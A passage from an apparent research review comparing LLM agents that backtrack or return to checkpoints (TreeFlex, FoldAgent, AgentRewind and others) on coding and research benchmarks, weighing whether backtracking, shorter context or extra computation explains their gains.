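This comparison doesn't include a flat ReAct agent, so it can't show whether a tree search fixes more bugs than a plain loop. FoldAgent with its released instructions behaved almost like a flat agent, because the untrained model opened a branch in only 2 of 1,500 runs. But 96% of those runs ended because the context was full, so a fair baseline would need to summarise old text, as Codex and Claude Code do.

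The rewritten instructions told FoldAgent to split each repair into small subtasks. Before training, this version scored only 1.6 points below *TreeFlex*, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was larger after training, partly because training made FoldAgent worse. FoldAgent's training reward counted a solution only if the agent formally declared that it was finished, but the test graded the final code either way. The two systems also had different tools and partly different training tasks. *TreeFlex* took 113 turns and 29 minutes per task after training, while FoldAgent with its released instructions took 49 turns and 6 minutes.

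### Whether going back is what helped

Unlike flat ReAct, *TreeFlex* can go back and keeps its working context short, and it also does more work. On the research questions, seven versions trained with slightly different objectives branched in between 44% and 83% of their training runs. Their accuracy stayed between 44.2% and 48.8% and didn't follow the branching rate. The version that branched most scored 46.7%, and the best one branched in 59%. If going back were the main cause of the gain, one might expect agents that branch more to score higher.

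On software tasks, the relation was even reversed, and models that went back in fewer runs solved more tasks. The untrained model returned to the root or an earlier node in 43.0% of its runs and solved 51.1% of the tasks. After the more successful of two forms of training, it returned in 12.2% of its runs and solved 54.9%. After the other form, it returned in 24.7% and solved 52.1%. In almost nine out of ten runs, the best software agent followed a single path through its saved nodes, much like a ReAct agent with regular checkpoints.

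These figures make it unlikely that frequent backtracking produced the gain, but they don't prove that going back is useless. A model that makes fewer mistakes has less reason to go back, and the returns that training removed may have been pointless. Similarly, the strongest model in the grid-puzzle undo experiments used the undo move least.

A shorter context doesn't explain much of it either, at least on the research questions. FoldAgent also keeps its context short, and it scored only 1.3 points above flat ReAct after training. Giving flat ReAct almost eight times as much context added 1.2 points, though this is a weak test because the agent rarely used the extra context. Half of its runs stayed within about 29,000 tokens.

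More computation is a stronger candidate explanation. Flat ReAct usually stopped after a handful of searches, even with plenty of room left, while the navigator kept sending the worker out again. FoldAgent made more than twice as many searches and reads as flat ReAct for almost no gain, so extra work alone may not be enough. Still, a useful control would be a flat agent that receives a new instruction each time it tries to stop but cannot return to an earlier node. Without it, we can't separate the benefit of having to ask for another line of inquiry from the benefit of starting that line at an earlier node.

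The experiments were also small. The research agent trained on 616 questions and the software agent on 250 tasks. Each version was trained only once, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs. The seven versions differed by up to 4.6 points, although all of them beat flat ReAct. *LongSeeker* (2026) also makes the effect of rolling back hard to isolate, because it trained a 30B search agent to edit its own context using five operations, including rolling back, compressing and deleting text.

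### Separating the parts of a return

Two studies without training separated the effects of the parts more clearly. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, gave a coding agent built on GPT-5.4 an extra action that returns it to a checkpoint it chooses. The program restores the files, cuts back the context, and then adds a note the agent wrote about the failed attempt. They tested the agent on 82 long engineering tasks, removing one part at a time.

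| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Plain loop, no return | 62.2% |
| Full return | 87.8% |
| Files not restored | 43.9% |
| Context not cut back | 65.9% |
| No note about the failed attempt | 51.2% |

Cutting the context back without restoring the files was much worse than never going back, as one would expect when the context no longer matches the environment. Going back without a note was also worse than the plain loop. A cleaner context helped by about 22 points, but only when combined with restoring the files and including a note.

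One task shows why restoring files mattered. The agent had to repair an image library and list a set of test files, six of which were broken on purpose. A wrong setting overwrote those six files. The plain agent later created new broken files, but they didn't match the originals. An agent that restarted from the beginning got the originals back but lost its finished repairs, and it failed in all 26 attempts. The agent with checkpoints returned to just before the files were overwritten, kept its repairs and completed the task.

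Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs in which the plain agent had got stuck and continued each from the same point, once with the plain loop and once with checkpoints. The plain loop recovered in 4 runs and the version with checkpoints in 15. The sample favours going back because it contains only states where moving forward had already failed repeatedly. The tasks favour it too, because many involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, and the agent received feedback on which requirement it had failed. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks, the gain over the plain loop was much smaller, from 78.7% to 83.1%.

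Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, ran a similar comparison on simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3. Plain ReAct solved 67.9% of the tasks. Adding only written notes raised this to 70.5%, adding only returns to an earlier state to 69.4%, and adding both to 76.8%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 271 tasks. If so, each addition alone gained only a few tasks, which could be chance, while the two together gained 24.

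The timing of returns mattered more than their number. The full system returned 0.92 times per task on average. When a reviewing model checked the run at fixed intervals, rather than at intervals adjusted to how doubtful the run looked, the agent returned 1.17 times per task and solved only 69.0% of tasks. An older method that returned about three times per task solved 53.5%, well below plain ReAct.
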